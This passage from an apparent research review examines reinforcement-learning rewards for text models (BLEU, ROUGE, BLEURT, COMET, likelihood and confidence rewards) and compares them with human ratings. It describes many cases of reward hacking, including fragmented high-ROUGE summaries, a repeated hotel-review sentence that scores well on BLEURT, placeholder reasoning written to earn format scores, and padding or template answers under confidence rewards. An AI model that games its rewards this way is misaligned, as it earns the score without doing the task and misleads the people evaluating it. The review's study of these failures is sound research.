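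Training on BLEU does not necessarily harm a model's mathematical ability when the training prompts are about other subjects. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, training on BLEU lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 69.4% to 68.0% and raised Qwen2.5-3B's from 54.0% to 59.9%. Training with the reward model gave similar accuracies, 68.8% for the 7B model and 59.6% for the 3B model.

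Short factual answers cause a related problem, even when they are correct. *Med-U1* (2025), a report on training a model to answer medical questions, gives an example where the reference was a full sentence stating that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta, a ratio of 6:1. The model answered with only the ratio, written as "6:01", and BLEU gave it 0.01. The developers replaced BLEU with the average of an exact-match score and ROUGE-L, so that a correct short answer could earn the full reward and a nearly correct one would still earn part of it.

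## Human raters and second metrics as a check on trained systems

The chat studies used another language model to judge their trained models, and two also used a few human raters. Researchers in translation and summarisation had started asking people to rate trained systems several years earlier, and their results were less favourable to BLEU and ROUGE. Some of these researchers later replaced BLEU and ROUGE with learned metrics, which caused other problems.

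### Google's translation system

Wu and colleagues trained their 2016 system with the next-token loss until it stopped improving, then continued training it to maximize the expected GLEU plus 0.017 times the log-likelihood of the reference translation. The likelihood term matters despite its small weight because GLEU never exceeds 1, while the log-likelihood is a sum over tokens. The model averaged about −1.46 per token on its English–French development data, so a 30-token reference has a log-likelihood of about −44, and 0.017 times that is −0.74.

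For the final comparison they combined eight models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| English–French translations | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
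| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 without any rise in the human rating. Wu and colleagues suggested three reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, the gain in BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. The first row of the table gives a rough way to judge these. Moving from the older system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 to the rating, and at that rate another 0.81 BLEU should add 0.14. If the difference between two ratings of the same sentence has a standard deviation of about one point, the average over 500 sentences has a standard error of 0.045, so 500 sentences would probably have been enough to detect a gain of 0.14. The rate may be lower for small changes within one system, however.

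Part of the gain in BLEU also duplicated the effect of corrections already in the system's beam search, which adjusted for length and penalised translations that left parts of the source untranslated. Without these corrections, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 32.0. With the corrections at their best settings for each model, the scores were 31.4 and 32.2, so the gain was about half as large. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to translate the whole sentence, which the search could already enforce. On English–German, BLEU for single models fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development set. Because of these doubts, Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

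### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Google's raters found no benefit, but they found no harm either. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) describes a case of clear harm. The task was to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the reward was ROUGE-L. One model trained on the reward alone after its next-token training. Another trained on a mixture that gave the reward a weight of 0.9984 and the next-token loss the remaining 0.0016. Five people rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it:

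| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE produced by far the least readable summaries. They often began well and then broke up into fragments. One summary of an article about a Formula One race contained the passage "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored a ROUGE-1 of 50, compared with 41.6 for the next-token model's version and 44 for the mixture's. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a string of fragments can score as well as a sentence, and a stray common word lowers the score only slightly and may well match something in the reference. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. The summaries from the model trained on it almost always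 ran to the maximum length and often stopped in the middle of a sentence.

A small amount of next-token loss repaired the damage and kept over half of the gain in ROUGE-1. It works similarly to the KL penalty, but pulls the policy toward the references instead of the starting model. The mixture scored 0.28 points higher than the next-token model in readability, which is a small lead for 100 articles. The raters scored only readability and relevance, so a readable summary with an unsupported claim could still have scored well. In the Formula One example, the mixture's summary describes Jenson Button as another driver's teammate, which the article does not support.

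Another remedy is to avoid using the reward to train the wording. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose sentences from the article, and a separate network rewrote them. Raters ranked these summaries above an earlier system's for relevance and readability. But the two systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

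### Stronger selection on ROUGE

Fragmented text might be caused by the training algorithm rather than by ROUGE. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of summaries of Reddit posts, tested ROUGE without training a model to maximize it. The researchers sampled N summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, for values of N up to 2,048, and kept the one with the highest ROUGE. They then asked people whether they preferred this summary to the one the post's author had written. They repeated the test using reward models they had trained on human comparisons, instead of ROUGE, to choose the summaries.

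As N grew, human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE rose to a peak and then declined. The peak came earlier and was substantially lower than with any of the reward models. All of these summaries came from an ordinary supervised model, so neither peakiness nor unstable updates can explain the result. This kind of selection also stays fairly close to the original model. The KL divergence of the selected summaries from that model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6.6 for N = 2,048, while one policy that the researchers trained hard against a reward model reached 250.

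That reward model also failed when summarizers were trained heavily against it. Light training against an early version produced summaries that people liked better, but with more training their preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. Some weaknesses of later versions were visible without training a summarizer against them. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters usually scored a reference summary higher after "What should I do?" was added to the end, for posts from a forum where nobody asks for advice.

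The study also measured how often each score picked the same summary as human labellers. ROUGE matched the labellers' choice about 57% of the time for pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time for pairs from the model trained on human feedback. On the latter pairs, the log-likelihood under the supervised model also dropped to 50% or below, and using a larger supervised model did not reliably help. Better summaries probably differ in subtler ways, which would make them harder for any score to rank, but the reward model still matched the labellers' choice 62% of the time, while the two fixed scores did no better than chance.

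ROUGE would also have ranked the finished systems wrongly. When each model chose its most probable word at every step, the models trained on human feedback scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones. But people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of that lead came from longer summaries, since correcting for length lowered the feedback models' preference rates by about five points.

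### Grammar correction

Human raters have also confirmed gains from overlap rewards. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to correct sentences by learners of English. Their reward was also called GLEU but differs from Google's metric. It resembles BLEU, with an extra deduction for every n-gram that the output shares with the learner's sentence but not with the reference. If the learner wrote "there idea" and the reference has "their ideas", an output that leaves the phrase unchanged gets no credit for it and loses some credit earned elsewhere.

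People ranked five versions of each sentence at a time, and a rating algorithm converted the rankings into one score per system:

| Test sentences | GLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 40.54 | −0.760 |
| Next-token training | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| GLEU reward | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human corrections | 62.37 | 1.565 |

The gain in the human score was 0.22 on both the test sentences and a second set, with 200 sentences in each. This is nearly a tenth of the distance between uncorrected sentences and human corrections. The cause is less certain than the gain, because the reinforcement learning model had 1.2 million updates in total while the other model had 900,000, and there was no run with a constant reward.

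The task probably suits an overlap metric unusually well. A corrected sentence keeps most of the original's wording, so there are few ways to write it, and each test sentence had four references. Even so, GLEU did not reliably match human judgments. On the test set, it ranked three older systems in the reverse of the raters' order, scoring the raters' last choice 5 points above their first. A metric that is good enough to improve one model can apparently still be poor at comparing different models.

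### BLEURT as a reward

BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference and predicts the score a person would give. It can reward a good paraphrase, so it might avoid the faults of BLEU. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) compared the two as rewards. For each source sentence, they generated ten candidates by beam search, picked the ones with the highest and lowest reward, and trained the model to give the better one a higher probability by a set margin.

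| | German–English | Russian–English | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, baseline | 30.21 | 34.20 | 28.81 |
| BLEU after smoothed BLEU reward | 30.98 | 35.11 | 28.92 |
| BLEU after BLEURT reward | 28.94 | 33.07 | 20.75 |
| BLEURT, baseline | 0.167 | 0.086 | 0.154 |
| BLEURT after smoothed BLEU reward | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.174 |
| BLEURT after BLEURT reward | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.202 |

On Japanese–English, the BLEURT reward raised BLEURT by 31% and cut BLEU by 28%. At most one of these changes reflects the change in quality, so the study turned to human raters. They compared 50 pairs of translations for each pair of models in each language, mostly by reading the reference, since few of them knew the source language. These are the shares of comparisons that each model won, with the three languages combined and the ties left out:

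| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward against baseline | 24% to 22% | 21% to 21% | 23% to 17% |
| Smoothed BLEU reward against baseline | 26% to 16% | 21% to 17% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT reward against smoothed BLEU reward | 27% to 23% | 23% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

Adequacy means that the translation has the right meaning, and coverage means that nothing is missing. Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT improves coverage, but the evidence is thin. With at most 150 comparisons, 23% to 17% is about 34 wins to 26, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. Smoothed BLEU has the largest lead over the baseline in the table, on adequacy, and chance would produce a lead of that size about 8% of the time. On Japanese–English alone, the raters divided almost evenly between the BLEURT model and the baseline,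 with 22% to 20% on coverage and 26% to 29% on adequacy.

A fall of 8 BLEU points had no visible effect on the human ratings of quality, although the BLEURT model's translations differed from the baseline's by an average of 12 tokens per sentence. The researchers also read 40 translations on which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than the baseline's, 10 about equal and 5 worse. But they noticed that changing one rare surname could shift the BLEURT score a great deal even if the rest of the translation stayed the same.

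Detecting a modest improvement takes many more ratings than this. If people really prefer the new system in 55% of the comparisons that are not ties, a study needs about 780 such comparisons for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If 60% of all comparisons are ties, as they were for coverage here, the study needs almost 2,000 sentences. The raters of the ROUGE summaries needed only 100 articles because the damage was so large.

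### Universal translations

Two years later, another group trained on BLEURT and got nonsensical translations. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to fine-tune the same kind of translation model on each of six metrics separately. The table gives the percentage change in several metrics on English–German at the point where the reward metric was highest. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

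| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | +1 | +1 | +1 | +5 | +4 |
| COMET | −15 | −3 | +2 | +13 | +11 |
| UniTE | −32 | −12 | 0 | +3 | +19 |
| BLEURT | −100 | −107 | +15 | −435 | −423 |
| BARTScore | −100 | −177 | −80 | −574 | −397 |

On 3,003 test sentences, the model trained on BLEURT produced one German sentence about a well-situated hotel with obliging staff 689 times, and a version with a different capital letter 386 times. Together these made up 36% of its output. BLEURT gave the sentence a score of 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score highly whatever the reference.

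They trace the hotel review to the data. The English–German training set contains many similar reviews, so the translation model could easily produce one. BLEURT's own training data came partly from the same kind of source, so the metric could easily overrate such text. Training on BARTScore, which measures quality by the probability a language model assigns, failed differently. In German–English, the translation model's most frequent output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

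The earlier study had found no collapse, perhaps because all of its experiments translated into English. Yan and colleagues also found that BLEURT was a reasonable reward in that direction, where training on it raised COMET and UniTE as well. Problems appeared in translation out of English. The BLEURT reward peaked after 100 updates on German–English but kept rising for 5,750 on English–German, which gave the policy far more training in which to exploit a flaw. A developer who tested the reward only on translation into English would have missed the problem.

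No human raters took part, but none were needed to detect a collapse this complete. Every other metric fell, and anyone who read a page of output would have seen the problem. The COMET and UniTE rows are much harder to interpret. In those rows, both metrics rose while BLEU fell by 15% or 32%. The translations may have improved while moving away from the wording of the references. But COMET and UniTE are built on the same pre-trained language model, so they may also miss the same errors. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

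Two methods prevented the collapse. The first mixed the BLEURT reward with the next-token loss in roughly equal parts, giving the loss a far larger share than Google had. The second averaged BLEURT with another metric, either BERTScore or COMET. The hotel review then disappeared. The entropy of the outputs rose from 6.58 bits to 11.55, the base-2 logarithm of 3,003, so practically every sentence got its own translation. A universal translation that scores well on one metric usually scores badly on another, so a policy can exploit the average only with a text that gets undeservedly high scores on both.

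### BLEU and COMETKiwi together

A mixture of metrics also did well with current methods. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to reason about a sentence before translating it. An output in the wrong format earned −3. An output in the right format earned 1 plus a score for the translation, which was BLEU, the learned metric COMETKiwi or the sum of the two. The researchers used a third metric, xCOMET, as an independent check. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

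| Reward | English–Chinese BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | Chinese–English BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Sum | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

The BLEU reward alone raised BLEU, but on Chinese–English it lowered both learned metrics. The COMETKiwi reward alone raised COMETKiwi but lowered BLEU well below the starting model's level in both directions. Training on the sum of the two rewards kept most of both gains. It also produced a higher BLEU than the BLEU reward alone, in both directions and for a model with 3 billion parameters. This may be because BLEU on a single sentence is too coarse to rank eight similar translations, and COMETKiwi supplies a ranking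 that often agrees with BLEU.

Feng and colleagues had no human raters, so any judgment of their models depends on how far one trusts xCOMET. On English–Chinese, the COMETKiwi reward raised xCOMET scores the most. Those translations may be the best, or the two metrics may merely resemble each other, since both were trained on human ratings of translations. The paper also compares its models with commercial ones by averaging all three metrics. On English–Chinese, the model trained on the sum of two of these metrics scores 62.25, against 62.42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its average therefore includes the metrics it was trained to improve, an advantage the commercial model presumably didn't have.

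Models could also exploit the format score. Llama and Tower models often filled the reasoning section with placeholder text, which received the same format score as real reasoning. Reading the outputs was enough to discover this, but no translation metric would have shown it because the metrics scored only the final translation.

### Using one metric for training and evaluation

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call the general problem metric interference: a developer builds a system with the help of a metric and then evaluates it with the same metric or a related one. They studied it mainly in decoding, where nothing about the model changes. The model writes 20 translations of a sentence, and the program outputs the one that scores best on average when the other candidates serve as its references. These are results for English–Chinese:

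| How the program chose the output | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 44.46 | 72.89 | 87.22 | 87.27 |
| Selection by BLEU | 44.34 | 72.79 | 87.17 | 86.82 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 39.14 | 74.33 | 87.06 | 87.61 |
| Selection by COMET | 40.21 | 72.55 | 88.38 | 87.95 |

Selecting translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by more than a point. By a conversion commonly used in translation research, a lead of that size means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this is an overestimate when the metric has already been used to choose the outputs. Their example is a system in the 2024 WMT translation task that selected its output by COMET and came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to the human raters.

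The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric. A test of this precaution measured how well various metrics agreed with human judgments on every pair of systems that included this one, using the WMT organisers' measure of agreement. COMET, the compromised metric, scored 0.828. Two other learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, did no better, at 0.820 and 0.822. chrF, which matches characters, was much worse, at 0.596.

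The chrF result affects how to read several of the tables above. A policy trained on a learned metric may lose BLEU only because its wording has moved away from the references, and it may gain on a related learned metric because the two metrics share errors. Neither a word-matching metric nor a second learned metric can therefore show whether the text improved, though a fall in every metric at once, as with the hotel review, leaves little doubt that it got worse.

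Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores with a regression that predicts COMET scores from other metrics. They trained it on translations that COMET had not selected, then applied it to the system that had used COMET. In the main test, agreement with human raters rose only from 0.8277 to 0.8278 for all pairs of systems and from 0.678 to 0.685 for pairs of strong systems. The best variant, which relied only on metrics that use a reference translation, reached 0.866 for all pairs.

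They expect interference to be weaker when a metric influences a model's training than when it selects the outputs directly. Their data-selection experiment fits this. A small model trained on the 80,000 sentence pairs that COMETKiwi rated highest, out of 10 million, scored better on every metric than one trained on a random sample, with a BLEU of 26.16 compared with 21.70. But they did not test reinforcement learning, and the universal translations show that it can do far more damage than choosing among 20 candidates from an ordinary model.

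Language models used as judges have the same weakness. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, to select Chinese–English translations, the average Prometheus 2 grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 also overrated the long answers that a reward model had encouraged.

The human ratings that researchers use to choose metrics can even introduce shared errors. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that the standard WMT comparison gives more weight to accuracy of meaning than to fluency, and that a large version of COMETKiwi has the same bias. The comparison overrates metrics with this bias, which gives developers a reason to build more of them. A policy trained on one such metric could become less fluent without a second such metric detecting it.

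Some developers now check their systems with human raters and with metrics other than the one they optimized. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with one version of COMETKiwi, evaluates them with five other metrics, including BLEU, and adds human ratings for English–Japanese. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a multilingual system on preferences from a learned metric. Its translations improved on both automatic metrics and human ratings, including in languages that the preference training had not covered. The gains in those languages are hard to explain by exploitation of the metric in particular languages.

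The WMT organisers replaced their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* with one based on professional annotators' judgments (Kocmi et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Few training experiments have the budget for that. Most of those described here had crowdworkers rate a few hundred sentences at most, or used no raters.

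## Rewarding text that a language model finds likely

Adding some next-token training fixed both the fragmented summaries and the universal translations. A more direct way to keep a policy's text natural is to reward it for being likely under a language model. In the experiments below, the scoring model is no better at the task than the policy, and it is often the model the policy started from or the policy itself.

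### Melodies

Jaques and colleagues built Sequence Tutor to combine handwritten rules with likelihood, and they also trained a model on the rules alone. They began with a small recurrent network that had learned to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 song files. It repeated itself badly: 63.3% of its notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. They then trained a copy of this network with reinforcement learning, while a frozen copy supplied p(a | s), the probability of the next note a after the notes s written so far. The reward for each note was

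r(s, a) = log p(a | s) + r_T(s, a)/c

where r_T is the score for following the rules and a smaller c gives the rules more weight. The rules came from a textbook on composition and favoured melodies that stay in key, start on the key's home note and repeat short motifs. Each excessively repeated note cost 100 points, while a melody with a single highest or lowest note earned only 3.

Instead of REINFORCE, they used Q-learning, in which the network estimates the total future reward for each possible next note. They tried three versions. The first, Q, uses the reward as it stands. Its best policy is deterministic, so after training they sampled notes at random, with higher estimates making a note more likely. The second version, Ψ, adds the entropy term that turns likelihood into a KL penalty. Its estimates satisfy

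Ψ(s, a) = r_T(s, a)/c + log p(a | s) + log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′), summed over the possible next notes a′

where s′ is the melody with a added. Ordinary Q-learning has the highest next estimate in place of the last term. The logarithm of the sum is a softer maximum, which is larger when several continuations are good. The third version, G, has the same objective, but the network learns only a correction to the frozen model, and the policy is proportional to p(a | s) · exp(G(s, a)).

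| 100,000 melodies per model | Original | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

When the policy was trained on the rules alone, the average log-probability of its notes under the frozen model fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026 per note. Jaques and colleagues call this essentially random under the frozen model, because the network chose among 38 options and 1/38 is about 0.026. Notes drawn uniformly at random would probably have scored even lower, since a model that concentrates probability on a few options gives many others far less than 1/38. But the policy had kept little of what the network learned from real songs. All three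 combined versions stayed above −3.65 over 3 million training steps.

In 192 comparisons, listeners rated all three versions significantly above the original network, and they rated Q and Ψ significantly above G. Because the rules-only model was not included, the ratings show that rules plus likelihood beat likelihood alone, but not that likelihood made the rule-based melodies more pleasant. Listeners had no significant preference between Q and Ψ, so the entropy term made no audible difference here, perhaps because sampling from Q's estimates had already restored some variety.

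### Molecules

Jaques and colleagues used the same method to generate molecules as strings of characters, where "C" is a carbon atom and "N" a nitrogen atom. The reward depended on whether the string described a valid molecule, how easy the molecule would be to make, how readily it would dissolve in an oily liquid rather than water (logP), and an estimate of how drug-like it was. The policy could exploit this reward by writing "N" over and over, or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues therefore added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data.

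After these patches, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8% and the average logP from 2.07 to 4.21. Drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although it was part of the reward. The policy had shifted to generating simple molecules with more carbon, which are more often valid and score well on logP and ease of synthesis.

The likelihood term did not prevent this because carbon was also very probable under the frozen model. The two scores had opposite faults in the melodies, where the frozen model gave repetition a high probability and the rules penalised it, but both scores favoured carbon in the molecules.

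### Replies that fit the message

Plain likelihood would be a poor reward for conversation, because a dull reply is probable after almost any message. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, worked with a network trained on film and television subtitles, which often answered "I don't know". That reply is common in subtitles and fits nearly every context. They therefore scored replies by an estimate of mutual information, which is high when the message and the reply predict each other:

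(1/Nₐ) · log p(a | m) + (1/Nₘ) · log p_back(m | a)

Here m is the message, a is the reply, and Nₐ and Nₘ are their lengths in tokens. The second model, p_back, predicts the message from the reply. Suppose the message is "How old are you?" and the reply "I don't know" averages −0.5 per token forward and −4.0 backward. The backward score is low because that reply could follow anything. If "I'm 16" scores −1.0 and −1.5, its total is −2.5, compared with −4.5 for "I don't know", so it gets the higher reward even though its forward score is lower. Both models learned from the same subtitles as the policy, so the improvement comes from using the data in both directions.

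Mutual information made up half of the final reward. A quarter penalised similarity between successive turns by the same speaker. For the last quarter, Li and colleagues listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and gave the policy more reward the less likely a standard model was to answer its turn with one of them. They first trained the policy on mutual information alone, then let two copies talk to each other for up to five turns and trained on the total reward.

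| | Next-token training | Mutual information, used to re-rank replies | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turns before a dull or repetitive one | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct word pairs per token | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

The number of turns is weak evidence because the test for dullness used a list of eight phrases much like the one in the reward. Human judgments are better evidence. Judges preferred the reinforcement learning model to the re-ranking system by 40% to 36% for single replies and by 72% to 12% for whole conversations. Both systems use mutual information, so the large gain in whole conversations must come mainly from the other parts of the reward and the simulated conversations.

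The policy still got stuck in loops. The repetition penalty compared only successive turns by the same speaker, and in one conversation the two copies took turns endlessly asking each other's name and age. Li and colleagues concede that no handwritten reward can cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ratings from people would be better.

### Probability as a fluency score

Likelihood can also have a smaller role, as one term that keeps the text fluent while other terms define the task. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model to rewrite sentences in another style, for example to turn a negative restaurant review into a positive one. Each token earned

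2.0 · style + 1.0 · content + 0.5 · fluency

A classifier supplied the style term, which applied only to the words that carried the style. The content term applied to the other words and counted short word sequences shared with the source sentence. The fluency term was each token's probability under a GPT model fine-tuned on the same kind of sentences. The policy had also started as a GPT model, so the model scoring fluency was no stronger than the policy.

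The fluency term uses a token's probability rather than its logarithm. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.001, their fluency terms differ by only 0.25 after weighting. With logarithms, the weighted difference would be 3.1, which the style term could never outweigh.

Human raters scored the rewritten reviews from 1 to 5. Training raised fluency from 3.87 to 4.64 for the best starting model, and the share of outputs rated at least 4 on style, content and fluency rose from 36% to 60%. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test the reward without its fluency term, so how much that term contributed is unknown. Giving each token its own reward seems to have helped a great deal. From a weaker starting model, fluency rose from 3.67 to 4.46 with token rewards, but only to 3.68 with rewards estimated from complete sentences.

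Their automatic evaluation also gives some evidence about how well likelihood measures fluency. They used a separate GPT-2 model to compute perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. On the task of making sentences more or less formal, the policy's outputs had a perplexity of 27.9 and the human sentences 91.9, so the policy's text was far more probable. But raters scored the human sentences higher for fluency, at 4.42 against 4.10. The reviews followed the same pattern. This fits the earlier finding that quality rises with likelihood only up to a point.

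### Rewards from the policy's own confidence

Since 2025, many researchers have trained models to solve problems without any answers, using the model's own confidence as the reward. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) traces the idea to a study of training on a single example, which reported in passing that minimising entropy alone improved reasoning. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems:

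| Reward | How the program computes it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the output's tokens | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Mean log-probability of the output's tokens | Repetitive padding |
| Negative entropy | Minus the mean entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetitive padding |
| Self-certainty | Mean KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the next-token distribution | Gradual decline |
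| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common in the group, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |

The first two rewards depend on which tokens the policy draws, while negative entropy and self-certainty depend on the probabilities of all the tokens it could have drawn. If the next-token probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the log-probability is −0.22 for the first token and −2.30 for either of the others. The negative entropy is −0.64 whichever token is drawn, so this reward is higher for outputs that lead into contexts where the next token is easy to predict. Majority vote measures confidence in the final answer, regardless of how the policy reached it.

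Rewarding the probability of the whole output, which is the product of its token probabilities, favors short answers, while rewarding the average log-probability per token favors padding. For example, if an output of 50 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 150 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.13 but lowers the probability of the whole output by 78%.

### Early gains and later collapse

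These rewards can work very well at first. On three sets of competition problems, a model trained with majority voting matched or exceeded one trained on the correct answers. Later in training, its accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of outputs per problem, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

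Weaker starting models can fail almost immediately. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which proposed self-certainty as a reward, also tested negative entropy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model that already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character for every prompt. Such a policy has zero entropy and so earns the highest possible reward. In longer runs with stronger models, negative entropy again caused more padding and worse degeneration than self-certainty.

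The starting model affects when training collapses more than most settings do. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a fine-tuned relative of the Qwen model remained stable. He et al. used the time to collapse as a test for choosing a model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

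### Sharpening what the model already knows

He and colleagues attribute both the gains and the collapse to sharpening, in which training makes the answers that the model already prefers more probable. Huang and colleagues had analysed this process for likelihood under a fixed starting model. Suppose that on six out of ten problems, a model's most common answer is right and appears 40% of the time. On the other four, its most common answer is wrong and the right one appears 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 36%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, although the model has not learned to solve any of the other four problems.

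Experiments on individual problems support this. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. For only three problems, training changed whether the model answered correctly when always choosing the most probable token. For the other 22, it just made the model more confident in its original answer.

They also prove that majority-vote training converges to the initial majority answer, if that answer stays in the lead. Each full update multiplies the answer's odds by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three updates. In four single-problem tests, the majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose above 98% within 50 steps.

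The KL penalty in the proof is relative to the latest policy, so it never holds the model near its starting point. If the penalty were always relative to the original model, the same answer would stop at 64%. In practice, adding a penalty of this kind delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, which He and colleagues take as a sign that regularisation cannot solve the problem. But they used β = 0.005, at which the best policy multiplies the odds by exp(200). A penalty this weak could hardly have prevented collapse. A much stronger one might, but it would also limit the gains.

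Sharpening alone also cannot explain how far accuracy falls. If the leading answer never changed, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the share of problems on which the majority was right at the start. Collapse, as defined by He and colleagues, is the point where the majority reward agrees with the true reward on fewer than 1% of outputs. A wrong answer outside the majority counts as agreement, because both rewards are zero, so a figure this low means that for nearly every problem, nearly all the outputs share the same wrong answer. The majority must therefore have changed on any problems where it was originally right. A model can get there by giving a stock answer to every problem, which earns the full reward, much as the hotel review did with BLEURT. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that prolonged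 majority-vote training can produce template answers.

The effect of dataset size fits this explanation. Over 600 steps, training never collapsed with 32 or 128 problems but always did with 512 or more. With few problems, the model can memorise an answer to each, and its policy changes less overall. After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was about half that after training on 512. Confidence rewards may therefore be safe for adapting a model to a small set of test questions, which is how several researchers have used them.

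Even the gains on small sets may depend little on whether the reward favors correct answers. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and training on them still improved performance on two sets of competition problems. The improvement cannot have come from the answers that were rewarded. Other Qwen models have shown similar gains from random rewards. He and colleagues also discuss a proposal that the early gains come from learning the expected answer format and the later losses from suppressing transitional words that help a model reason.

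Yang and colleagues give two conditions for entropy minimisation to help: the model must already produce good solutions fairly often, and it must be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Zenn and Geiping found that the second condition often fails among answers to the same question. Their one exception was a mathematics benchmark, and researchers have tested confidence rewards mostly on mathematics. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude from earlier theory that such rewards cannot add information, so what they achieve is limited by the answers the starting model can already reach.

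### Confidence combined with outside evidence

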